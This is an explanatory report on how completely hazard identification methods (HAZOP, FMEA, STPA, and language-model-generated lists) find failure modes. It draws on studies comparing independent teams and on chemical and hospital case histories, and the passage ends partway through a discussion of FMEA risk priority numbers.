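# Can language models find the hazards of AI deployments without missing failure modes?

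## What hazard identification does and how a list can be incomplete

Hazard identification is the stage of safety engineering in which people list, before a system goes into use, the ways it could cause harm. Engineers then judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide what to build or change in response. Chemical companies have worked this way since the 1970s, and aviation, nuclear power and medicine have their own versions. More recently, engineers have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write part of these lists, and AI developers have begun to need such lists for their own products. The problem of knowing how much a list leaves out is older than both developments.

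A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a toxic liquid held under pressure. A failure mode is a specific way a part, a step or a whole system can fail to do what it should, such as a valve sticking shut or a nurse skipping a check. A scenario links a cause, the deviation it produces and the consequence in one entry, for example "the pump loses power, the cooling water stops, the reactor overheats".

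When AI is involved, hazard identification examines the deployment, meaning an AI system in a particular use, with its users, data, tools, permissions and surrounding procedures. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards it identifies come from actions that start too early, steps that fall out of time with each other, and people who misread the robot's state, rather than from broken components. Someone who analysed the arms without the patient and the radiographer could not have identified those hazards.

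A hazard missing from the list gets a safeguard only by luck, because nobody specifies an alarm or a relief valve for an event that nobody has thought of. For example, on 19 December 2007, T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive when the operators reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the runaway reaction hazard. The cooling system had no backup, and the relief system could not vent the pressure of a runaway reaction.

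The Board's laboratory tests, summarised in *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), showed that the recipe could set off two heat-producing reactions, the one T2 intended and another that began above 390°F, slightly hotter than normal production. The owners had degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering, and the plant had already had several near-misses. According to *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023), by the consultancy ioMosaic, the Board found no evidence that T2 ever carried out a hazard and operability study, the procedure most of the chemical industry uses to look for such events.

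### HAZOP on a cooling-water line

Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in Britain. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, trace its spread to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people after a hastily assessed bypass pipe leaked. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the usual team as five to eight people, including the designers and the future operators, who go through the plant's drawings under an experienced chair who is independent of the operator.

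The example here is a reactor from a teaching exercise by John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A toxic catalyst flows into the vessel, and the reaction gives off heat and builds pressure. Water and a condenser carry the heat away. Suppose also that a pump pushes the water through a strainer and that the reactor has a high-temperature alarm.

The team begins by choosing a section small enough to discuss as one thing, here the water line from the pump to the reactor. The process engineer then states the design intent, for example that the line should deliver 200 litres of water a minute whenever catalyst is flowing. The rest of the analysis considers departures from that intent, so it will be vague if the intent is.

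Next the chair takes the team through the guide words, which are short prompts. The common set has seven: NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN. The team combines each with a parameter such as flow, temperature or pressure. For example, NO with flow gives the deviation "no cooling water reaches the reactor".

Now the team looks for causes. *Hazard & Operability Studies*, by the supplier Lihoutech, gives pump failure as an example of a fairly obvious cause and relies on the team's imagination for less obvious ones. Mocellin and colleagues add blockages, leaks and wrongly operated check valves. For each credible cause, the team works out the consequence as if the existing protection did not work. Loss of cooling water, for example, can lead to a runaway reaction, then overpressure in the vessel, then a release of chemicals. The team then lists the safeguards already in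 the design and judges whether they are enough. If they are not, it records an action and the name of the person responsible for it. The chair should keep the team from trying to solve problems on the spot, since the meeting is for finding them.

For NO flow, the worksheet might read as follows.

| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump loses power | Runaway reaction, vessel bursts, toxic release | High-temperature alarm | Process engineer to assess a standby pump on a separate supply |
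| Strainer blocks | Same | High-temperature alarm | Instrument engineer to add a low-flow trip that shuts off the catalyst |
| Maintenance crew leaves a valve shut | Same | High-temperature alarm | Operations manager to add a valve check before start-up |

Each row is one scenario. The team then moves to MORE flow, LESS flow and so on, marks the line as finished, and starts on the next one. After the last line it reviews the whole drawing with broader prompts such as start-up, shutdown and breakdown.

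The prompts are useful when they raise a deviation that nobody would otherwise have thought of. In the department's filled-in example, a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene, the team applies REVERSE flow to a condenser and realises that the column will suck in air as it cools after shutdown. The air could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. The same worksheet has an entry for lost cooling water, which lists a backup supply among the suggested remedies. A later, more detailed study rejected the backup as unjustified and kept two cheaper changes. An entry therefore ensures that somebody has to decide what to do about a hazard, but it doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard.

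According to Mocellin and colleagues, a HAZOP rests on heuristics, and its formal structure gives practitioners a feeling of thoroughness but no guarantee that they have found all the important deviations and scenarios. Their account is more convincing than the claim in the department's guidelines that guide words ensure the questions cover every conceivable departure from the design intention. A team can work through every combination of section, parameter and guide word, provided that it chose the sections and parameters well. But the causes and consequences inside each combination come from the people in the room, and the method offers them little help. At T2, the prompt MORE temperature would have raised the right question, but to answer it someone had to know, or test, what the mixture did above 390°F.

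Many teams record only the deviations that need attention. This saves secretarial work, and the department accepts it in most cases, but a later reader cannot always tell whether the team considered and dismissed an unrecorded deviation or never discussed it.

### FMEA and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts. The analyst takes each piece of equipment (or each step of a procedure), lists the ways it can fail, and follows each failure forward to its effects. One row for the same reactor would be:

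| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | System response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pump | Stops while the reactor is running | Water flow ceases, reactor temperature rises | High-temperature alarm | Operator closes the catalyst valve |

If the pump can stop, the analyst adds a row for it without having to settle why it would. Many teams also give each row a risk score, which helps to rank the rows but does not add any. FMEA is built to find single failures with serious effects, and the New South Wales Department of Planning judges it ineffective for combinations of equipment failures. The Department also says that analysts using the method do not usually consider human operators specifically. An analyst could easily miss the danger of the pump stopping while the temperature alarm is out for repair, because the two events are in separate rows and each looks tolerable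 on its own.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead identifies control actions that are unsafe even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps, and Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* works through most of them on the reactor.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which here are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, along with the states of the whole system that could cause them, such as a release of the toxic chemical. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram that shows which people or components command which others and what feedback they get back. In the reactor, an operator starts and stops the process through a computer, which opens and closes the water and catalyst valves.

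The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the command "open catalyst valve", one unsafe control action is that the computer opens the catalyst valve while the water valve is not open. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain how this could happen. In one scenario, the computer sends the command to open the water valve and receives no confirmation of the valve's position, but its program treats the command as carried out. A second program, working as designed, is holding the water valve shut for a cleaning cycle. The computer then opens the catalyst valve. An FMEA would have no row for this scenario because no component has failed.

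Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. They may well be, but only in the limited way that guide words are. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which a command becomes dangerous and the reasons a controller might give it then. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas's goals for a new, more formal procedure still included a way to review scenarios for completeness and find gaps.

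The developers of STPA also report that it finds everything the older methods find and more. In one case from the tutorial, an FMEA of a blood gas analyser found 75 accident causes and a student's STPA found 175. Such counts are weak evidence, as the next few paragraphs explain. A more interesting result comes from a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which the analysts did not know that an accident had occurred. Of the methods compared, only STPA found the accident's actual scenario. However, this result covers only one accident and comes from a summary by STPA's own advocates.

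### Recall, precision and agreement

Three measures help distinguish such claims. Recall is the share of the real hazards that a list contains. Precision is the share of a list's entries that are real and relevant hazards. Agreement is the overlap between lists that people made independently for the same system. One simple way to compute it for two lists is to divide the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one.

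Imagine a plant with exactly 20 real hazards, and four teams that analyse it separately.

| Team | Entries | Real hazards among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| B | 30 | 8 | 27% | 40% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| D | 10 (identical to C's) | 8 | 80% | 40% |

Team B wrote two and a half times as many entries as team A but found fewer of the hazards. Its other 22 entries might be events that cannot happen in this plant, or the same event in different words. The length of a list therefore doesn't measure recall. Comparing 175 causes with 75 doesn't show how many of the extra hundred are real, or whether the shorter list included something the longer one lacked.

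Teams C and D agree completely, but both miss the same 12 hazards and include the same two wrong entries. This can easily happen when two teams have the same training and work from the same drawing and checklist. A manager who sees two matching lists may take the match as proof that the job is done.

Low agreement between teams is easy to misinterpret. Suppose that teams A and B share six entries, all of them real hazards. Their two lists together have 36 distinct entries, so agreement is 6 out of 36, or about 17%. Each list lacks real hazards that the other has, but the merged list contains 12 of the 20 real hazards, a recall of 60%, which is higher than any of the four teams achieved alone.

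### Why the total is unknown

The example gives the number of real hazards as 20, but a real team doesn't know the total. A reviewer can check precision by comparing each entry with the drawings, the chemistry or the code. Computing recall requires the full set of real hazards, including those no one has imagined, and anyone who had that set wouldn't need the analysis. A team at T2 that scored its list against everything its members knew could have reached 100% recall and still missed the reaction that destroyed the plant.

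Even a perfectly informed reviewer would have to decide what counts as one hazard. "Loss of cooling" can be one entry, or thirty if the analyst lists every valve and power supply separately. Leveson and Thomas advise listing only about seven to ten system-level hazards. They class brake failure as a cause of a hazard, but another analyst might list it as a hazard. Two studies can therefore report quite different recall for the same list if they divide hazards into entries differently.

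Researchers therefore use three substitutes for the unknown total number of hazards. The first is a reference list written by experts. Recall then means the share of the experts' hazards that a new list recovers, which leaves out any hazards the experts overlooked. The second is the record of later incidents. Back-testing checks whether the list contained what went wrong. An incident proves that its hazard was real, but a record without incidents proves little. T2, for example, made 174 batches before one exploded. The third is the overlap between independent searches, which a technique called capture-recapture uses to estimate how many hazards they all missed.

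### Where a language model's list comes from

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. When someone asks for the hazards of a reactor, the model therefore produces a list that fits the request and resembles the safety documents, textbooks and accident reports in its training data. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning first, and some can look up documents or run calculations. None of this makes the model go through a plant section by section unless the request or the surrounding software sets the work up that way.

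The answers vary because the software usually picks among likely tokens partly at random. An early difference affects what follows, so a list that opens with pump failure is likely to continue differently from one that opens with operator error. Rewording the request has a similar effect. Even with the randomness turned off, tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can sometimes change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Ten runs may therefore include more real hazards between them than any single run. But the runs are not independent, because they all rely on the same training and the same description of the plant. A hazard that nothing in the description suggests can be missing from all ten.

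## Separate HAZOP teams studying the same chemical plant

If two competent teams independently carry out a HAZOP on the same plant, each team's list can be used to check the other's. Such comparisons are rare because a HAZOP takes a group of specialists days or weeks. Several people who have published comparisons also sell hazard studies or promote a rival method, which could bias their counts.

### How far the lists agree

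The most reassuring figures come from Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that says it has led many thousands of HAZOPs. At several sites, it had two different but equally expert teams study the same unit. It reports that the teams' findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. The firm, which sells such studies, doesn't describe how it designed these experiments, say how many sites or scenarios they covered, or define overlap or a major scenario.

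The missing definition affects the overlap percentage. If each team recorded 100 findings and 80 of them appear on both lists, the overlap is 80% of either team's list but 67% of the 120 distinct findings. The 5% figure also compares each team only with the other, so it does not count a scenario that neither team thought of as a miss.

*PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) found much less agreement. PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the usual American term for HAZOPs and similar studies. Schmidt and Herbig, of the consultancy Bluefield Process Safety, took two processes that each ran at several sites and compared the sites' HAZOPs. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's HAZOP as in all of them.

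A rough calculation shows that this result is far from a 5% miss rate. Suppose each of three sites independently has the same chance of listing any given hazard. Hazards on only one list would be as common as hazards on all three if that chance were about 63%. If it were 95%, hazards on all three lists would outnumber hazards on only one by about 120 to 1. But some hazards are easier to spot than others, and the 5% applies only to major scenarios, so both results could be correct.

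Schmidt and Herbig say the results differ partly because teams structure their methods differently and disagree about how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Even after allowing for this, teams make different recommendations. Supposedly identical plants are also rarely identical. If one site draws its cooling water from a river and another from a tank, a blocked river intake belongs on only one of the lists, so some of the disagreement is correct. Schmidt and Herbig think people are wrong to expect objective results from a HAZOP. They see its value in the discipline it imposes on a team and the record it leaves of the team's subjective judgements.

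An EU project called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, had seven teams analyse the same chemical plant. *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the exercise. The teams came from organisations such as the British safety regulator, the Dutch research institute TNO and the University of Bologna. The plant was an ammonia store with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks. All the teams had the same documents, the same single site visit and the same answers to their questions, but they used different methods. Some worked forwards from deviations and failures, with HAZOP or something like it, some worked backwards from possible accidents, and some went through the plant area by area with checklists.

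The seven teams selected scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but all of them identified the most important hazardous events. This is the best evidence available that competent analysts with different habits identify the same worst accidents. However, Lauridsen and colleagues could only judge the importance of events that somebody had listed.

The teams then estimated how often a shared set of accidents would happen, but they were not always analysing the same thing. For a major leak from the ammonia feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. Their estimates for a truck breaking away from its unloading arm ranged from once in about 270 years to once in nearly 7 million years. The six teams that calculated probabilities agreed that the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank was among the least likely accidents. The seventh team instead counted how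 many independent failures each accident would need, and ranked the rupture among the most likely.

Judgements about frequency also affect which scenarios a team keeps. To choose scenarios for detailed study, most of the teams dropped those with the mildest consequences, then those with slightly worse consequences and the lowest frequency. A team could therefore think of a scenario but drop it because they judged it to be rare, and anyone comparing the final selections would count it as a miss.

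In a much earlier Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas compared independent analyses of the same object, using HAZOP and a second method called work safety analysis. Suokas also checked the results against other methods and real accidents. The analyses produced a large amount of valuable information but had some obvious gaps, which Suokas attributed largely to the way people search. Both methods rely on heuristics rather than an algorithm that covers every case, so a HAZOP team moves on when nobody can think of anything else.

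Different methods also miss different things. Suokas and Karvonen (1985), in *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, compared manual HAZOPs with computer-built fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. The trees covered part of a phenol plant and a system that feeds black liquor, a by-product of papermaking. They lacked some of the hazardous deviations in the HAZOPs, mainly because the computer's models of the components were incomplete, but they gave some of the causes more accurately.

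MacGregor's *Results Matter* reports a much wider gap between two studies of a delayed coker, a refinery unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. After one team had completed an ordinary HAZOP of the unit, a different team, with one operator in common, studied it by a method that MacGregor promotes. Before the meeting, the leader follows the flow through the plant and lists what could go wrong at each component, including operators' mistakes. The team then works out the consequences and adds any causes the leader missed. The counts below are for the parts of the unit that both studies covered.

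| | HAZOP | MacGregor's method |
|---|---|---|
| Causes listed | 688 | 1,470 |
| Causes absent from the other list | 95 | 1,024 |
| Recommendations arising from those causes | 27 | 111 |

About 86% of the HAZOP's entries had a counterpart in the second study, but only 30% of the second study's entries had one in the HAZOP. The 30% can't be treated as the HAZOP's recall, because MacGregor did not establish how many of the extra causes were credible, and a leader who lists every component failure separately will write more entries for the same hazards. The 95 causes that only the HAZOP team found are stronger evidence of missed hazards, because MacGregor had good reason to want that number to be small. The team thought these causes serious enough to make 27 recommendations.

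### Lists checked against accidents

An accident can reveal a hazard that every team missed and that comparing their findings would not show. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 disturbances and accidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which contributing factors an analyst would have identified with HAZOP, FMEA, a method aimed at human error or one aimed at management.

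Overall, they judged that the methods would have caught 55% of the contributors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and the flow of information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors, and operators' misdiagnoses of what the process was doing.

These numbers are a kind of hypothetical recall, because Suokas and Pyy judged what the four methods would have found instead of running them on the plants. They already knew what had happened in each case, which may have made some causes look easier to foresee than they were. The 55% pools all four methods, so it is not a score for HAZOP alone. The difference between equipment and management is probably more reliable than the overall figure, because the same people judged both in the same way.

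*Importance of the quality management of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1993) instead assessed four real, completed safety analyses against operating experience and found problems typical of how people carry out such work.

Taylor (2016), in *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, followed real plants for much longer. Quantitative risk analysis (QRA) estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. Taylor had 92 of these analyses from a 36-year period, mostly for plants that were already running, and regular follow-up showed what happened afterwards. The plants had 26 major accidents. The analyses had predicted 20 or 21 of them, or roughly 80%, because Taylor gives the number missed as five in one place and six in another.

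That is much better than 55%, but Taylor's group combined HAZOPs with risk calculations and plant inspections, and later added case histories of earlier accidents. On the other hand, the accident record may make the lists look worse than they were, because a listed hazard that a company fixes no longer causes accidents and drops out of the count. Taylor calculates that the analyses prevented many more accidents than the 26, and near misses confirmed this in six cases.

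Taylor classes four of the unlisted accidents as unpredictable with the knowledge of the time. In one, rain wetted a drying material, which released hydrogen sulphide. In another, hydrogen exploded inside a diesel storage tank. The other two were an unexplained runaway reaction and a fire in activated carbon mixed with lime dust, and laboratories could not reproduce either. The diesel tank explosion arguably does not belong in this group, because the analysts could have known about the hazard from a published account of a similar explosion, although they were unaware of it. Taylor recommends accompanying every HAZOP with a study of past accidents.

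The analysis omitted a fifth accident because it did not cover mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. Suokas and Pyy had found the same weakness nearly thirty years earlier.

Most of Taylor's 26 accidents happened even though they were on the lists. On one gas platform, managers rejected a formal work-permit system because there was no room for a permit office. Six years later, contractors who were about to repair a pressure switch failed to isolate the equipment first. The explosion destroyed the platform and killed 11 people.

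### An explosion that two hazard studies had missed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated an accident whose scenario was missing from the list of hazards. On 8 April 1998, operators at a Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey, were making a dye called Yellow 96 by heating two chemicals together in a 2,000-gallon vessel. The reaction gave off heat faster than the cooling system could remove it, and the temperature rose until a second reaction began to decompose the mixture. The contents burst out and ignited, injuring nine employees, two of them seriously.

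Morton had assessed the hazards of this process in 1990, when designing it, and again in 1995. According to the Board, neither study addressed the danger of a runaway reaction. Morton's researchers had identified both reactions during development and found that the decomposition began at about 195°C. But the safety information that reached the plant described only the intended reaction, and the 1995 team based its study on that information.

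The owners of T2 Laboratories had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. At Morton, people in the company knew about the second reaction, but the team that needed to know did not.

Many of the accidents that the Board investigates follow this pattern. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), Kaszniak, who worked at the Board, blames the continued misapplication of hazard studies for leaving hazards undetected or unappreciated. According to MacGregor's summary, the paper draws on 21 incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing factor was a failure to identify credible causes. The Board picks serious accidents to investigate, so these cases don't show how often an ordinary HAZOP misses something.

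### Why teams miss hazards

Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, cite a critical review by Paul Baybutt, who drew on long experience of HAZOPs to describe many ways they go wrong. They conclude that even after great effort, a team cannot be sure it has defined all the important scenarios. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), a consultancy's note on a journal article, divides the causes of missed scenarios into technical limits of the methods, human behaviour during the sessions, and poor quality control.

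Process Improvement Institute says the biggest gap is in what the team sets out to study. The firm says 70 to 80% of major accidents happen outside normal running, for example during startup, shutdown or maintenance on a live plant. It has audited thousands of HAZOPs and says more than 80% of them did not cover these periods properly. Tew and Bridges, who work for the firm, add in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most studies address less than 10% of the hazards of such operations.

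The team in the cooling-water example began from a design intent of 200 litres a minute whenever catalyst is flowing, which describes a plant that is already running. Startup is a sequence of steps, and the danger may be that someone opens the catalyst valve before the water valve. To find that hazard, the team has to do a second study, at additional cost, in which it goes through the written procedure step by step and asks what happens if the operator skips a step or does it wrongly.

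The precise percentages come from a firm that sells such studies, but independent research supports the general point. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that they handled startup, shutdown and maintenance differently. The researchers considered some of the companies' procedures deficient in this respect.

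Teams can also leave out equipment. The HAZOP of the coker omitted items such as the chemical injection systems, the steam turbines that drove some of the pumps, and the coke-handling machinery. When the second team studied this equipment, it listed 425 causes and made 29 recommendations. MacGregor partly attributes such omissions to crowded drawings, which make it hard to notice when a piece of equipment belongs to no section. Some companies speed up their studies by merging pipes and vessels into very large sections, but Primatech warns that this complicates the analysis and may cause the team to miss scenarios.

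Drawings can also be wrong. The coker team assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, so it did not consider valves left in the wrong position. An operator in the room may know that a drawing is out of date but not say so. MacGregor suggests that operators may be unsure of the facts, think the error unimportant, or have lost track of which valve the team is discussing. In *HAZOP failure* (2013), Feltoe, a HAZOP practitioner in New Zealand, points out that if engineers later change the design without proper control, the study of the changed areas becomes meaningless.

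At a heavy-oil facility, MacGregor compared a HAZOP with a list of causes that the other method had produced from the drawings alone. The HAZOP contained five causes that nobody could have found from the drawings, involving the physical location of equipment, special maintenance problems, and how often crews sent cleaning devices through the pipeline. Only people who worked at the site knew these things, so a team without them would have missed all five causes.

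Combined failures are hard for a different reason, which is that a HAZOP team looks at one section at a time. The team may consider a pump stopping in one section and a valve failing in the next, but a power cut can stop several pumps, disable some valves and switch off the electric heating on pipes all at once. A safeguard that can handle one of these failures may not be able to handle them all together. Loss of compressed air, which moves many of the valves in a plant, raises the same problem. The HAZOP of the heavy-oil facility included no failures of this kind.

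Nearly everyone who has led HAZOPs mentions tiredness. Pasman and Rogers say that a team gets much less done in the afternoon after a morning of brainstorming, and report the usual advice to limit sessions to half a day. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies set a maximum number of hours, some only advised one, and some did neither. They also say that the same scenario can come up under several guide words, which gives the team a second chance to catch it but makes the meetings tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes.

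There is little numerical evidence for fatigue. In the heavy-oil study, the HAZOP team listed about as many causes as the rival method in the first two sections, but only 39% as many in the third and 20% in the fourth. MacGregor thinks the team was tired or running out of time. But at a natural gas well, the percentages were 46%, 44%, 63% and 90%, so this team did better as it went on.

Weak leadership makes most of these problems worse. A HAZOP leader should help estimate how long the study will take, but Feltoe says companies often just announce the time available. Participants with flights booked are under even more pressure to finish. A senior manager in the room can intimidate others into silence. A design engineer who answers every suggestion with reasons why it can't happen can turn the meeting into an argument with the leader, and hazards then go unrecorded. In Feltoe's experience,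 the most common problems are too little time and a design that nobody has properly reviewed before the HAZOP.

Many of these weaknesses are well known and still occur. In July 2025, AIChE, the professional body for American chemical engineers, published a list of ten common misses in hazard studies. They included stopping the analysis at "the vessel overpressures" without considering what happens next, failing to document fires, and involving too little of the team. Two of MacGregor's three HAZOPs had not considered fire.

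### What repeat studies still find

Large plants repeat their HAZOPs, often every five years. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) reports on ExxonMobil's refinery and petrochemical site at Fawley in England. On several common types of refinery unit, each successive HAZOP found substantially fewer medium and high risks. Kenny, who works for ExxonMobil, sees this as the expected result of a thorough method, because the early studies found the serious risks and the company dealt with them, leaving fewer for later studies to find.

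That may well be right, but studies that all miss the same hazards would produce the same pattern. Suppose a unit has 20 serious hazards, five of which depend on a reaction that nobody at the site knows about. The first study finds 12 and the second finds three more. The third finds nothing new, and neither would a fourth if the site used the same kind of people, the same drawings and the same guide words. The company would see the same results if the unit had only 15 serious hazards and the studies had found them all.

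The worst accidents are rare even where the hazard is real, so a plant's record without them doesn't show that its HAZOP teams found every hazard. Kenny notes that Fawley has had no major accident within the memory of its operating staff, and that its investigators traced only two root causes to the risk assessment system in 2017 and 2018. But Rushton and colleagues say that around fifteen years of satisfactory operation on an offshore plant would not be enough to show that an emergency trip is reliable.

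Searching differently is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Fawley began alternating its full HAZOPs with a shorter review focused on what has changed since the last study and on data from the running plant. On one petrochemical unit, the reviewers noticed many near-miss reports about alarms that warn of too much liquid in a tower. An earlier assessment had rated this risk at Fawley as low. Overfilling a similar tower caused the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

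The reviewers found in the records that the worst of the alarms had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp increase on earlier years. Problems with the steam supply were shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and during a typical restart the liquid rose above the top of its normal range. Operators could easily have begun to treat the alarm as routine. The site had also cut its tests of the alarm from several a year to one every three or four years. The team concluded that the frequency in the old assessment was too low by a factor of ten, and raised the risk to medium. The unit had eight such towers, so this produced eight medium risks.

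The earlier HAZOP had listed the overfilling hazard, so Fawley's result is not an example of a missing entry. The plant had gradually changed since then, and nobody had rechecked the entry's assumptions. Still, the case shows that there was something important left to learn even though repeated HAZOPs were finding little. The first two reviews of this kind at Fawley produced about half as many comments as a full HAZOP would have, but identified more of the significant risks.

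### Whether the method is at fault

Process Improvement Institute defends HAZOP, provided it is done well. The team must study startup, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It needs an experienced leader, experts from the unit, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the process. The firm says a team that meets these conditions will find most scenarios and nearly all the major ones, and that when an accident does happen, the team's report will already describe it. Where a site did not understand its own chemistry, the firm attributes the problem to how managers handled safety information. It thinks the industry's first priority should be to start studying non-routine operations.

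Much of the evidence fits this view. Morton's team lacked a fact that the company had, the analysis didn't list one of Taylor's accidents because it excluded human error, and the coker HAZOP missed whole systems that were outside its assigned scope. Better scope and inputs would have helped in all three cases, without any change to the guide words.

The claim is hard to test. When a team misses a scenario, people can nearly always say afterwards that someone lacked expertise or that the team did not understand the process well enough. A fair test would need an independent assessor to certify, before any accident, that a HAZOP met the conditions. The plant's later record would then count for or against the method.

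Some weaknesses remain even with good inputs. Rushton and colleagues observe that some guide words are ambiguous when applied to certain layouts, and that a team can consider the right deviation without recognising its cause or consequence. MacGregor argues that starting from a deviation leads people to invent complicated causes and overlook simple ones, such as a check valve that sticks open. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and says that only an approach covering the whole system can make it complete. Completeness seems too much to expect of any approach, since the runaway reaction among Taylor's accidents remained unexplained even after it happened.

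If the defenders are right that most misses come from scope and inputs, the 80% overlap is less reassuring than it looks, because two teams studying the same unit would normally receive the same drawings and instructions about what to cover. Their lists could overlap by 80% even if an error in the drawings had misled both teams, or if neither had studied startup because the client left it out.

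## Two hospital teams analysing the same drug process with FMEA

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), a doctoral thesis, compares two teams' separate analyses of how staff at an English hospital trust prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin. Patients receive these antibiotics through a vein. Too much can damage the kidneys and hearing, and too little may leave the infection untreated, so staff measure the level of the drug in the blood and adjust the dose. The thesis includes both teams' worksheets in full, so an outsider can check how Shebl matched one team's entries with the other's. Published comparisons of HAZOPs rarely include enough detail for such a check.

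Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams worked under the same hospital policies, had the same facilitators and started with the same first and last steps of the process. Nobody in either team had done an FMEA before.

### What each team listed

The teams divided the process into similar steps. Team one had eight main steps and team two had ten, and both lists matched what Shebl had seen while shadowing pharmacists on the wards for two weeks. The teams differed much more in what they thought could go wrong.

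| | Team one | Team two | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

Shebl gives the overlap in failures as 17%, which is 17 divided by the 100 entries on the two lists. But the lists contained only about 83 distinct failures, so about 20% of them appeared on both, and the shared failures made up 34% of each team's list. Even this overlap depended on fairly generous matching. For example, Shebl matched team one's "not finding the doctor" to write a prescription with three separate team two entries about a doctor failing to write one.

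If a researcher had used either team's list as the reference, the other team's recall would have been only about a third.

Some of the differences came from who was on each team. Only team one, which included a laboratory manager, listed a blood sample going down the wrong pneumatic tube, and only team two, which had four pharmacists, listed a prescription that no pharmacist checked. The instructions probably added to the effect, since the facilitators asked members to list failures they encountered in their daily practice. A nurse and a microbiologist encounter different failures, so a team that works from memory will list failures that reflect its members' jobs.

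### The risk priority number

The teams then scored each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe its effect would be, how likely it was, and how hard it would be to detect before it reached the patient. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Hospitals use it to decide which failures to deal with first.

Team two's numbers for the 17 shared failures added up to 4,518, against 1,165 for team one, and the teams did not give the same number to any failure. For example, team one thought a dose was given at the wrong time once every six months to a year and gave this failure 100, while team two thought it happened every three or four days and gave it 576.

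No failure was in the top five of both lists. If the trust had acted on every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have dealt with three from team one's list and 34 from team two's. With a cut-off of 200, it would have dealt with none of team one's. A low score can therefore have much the same result as leaving a hazard off the list.

One team was more pessimistic than the other, and when scores are multiplied, a general shift in pessimism can change the order of the failures. The difference might not matter if both teams still put the failures in the same order. Shebl illustrates how the order can change with two imaginary failures.

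| | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number | The same, with every score one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 |
| Failure B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

The first team would deal with B before A, but a slightly more pessimistic team would reverse that order, even though it agreed with the first about how the two failures compare on every scale.

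The problem arises because the scales are ordinal. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Numbering the categories from 2 to 11 instead of 1 to 10 would record the same judgements but reverse the order of A and B. A ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels can't reliably show which failure is more dangerous.

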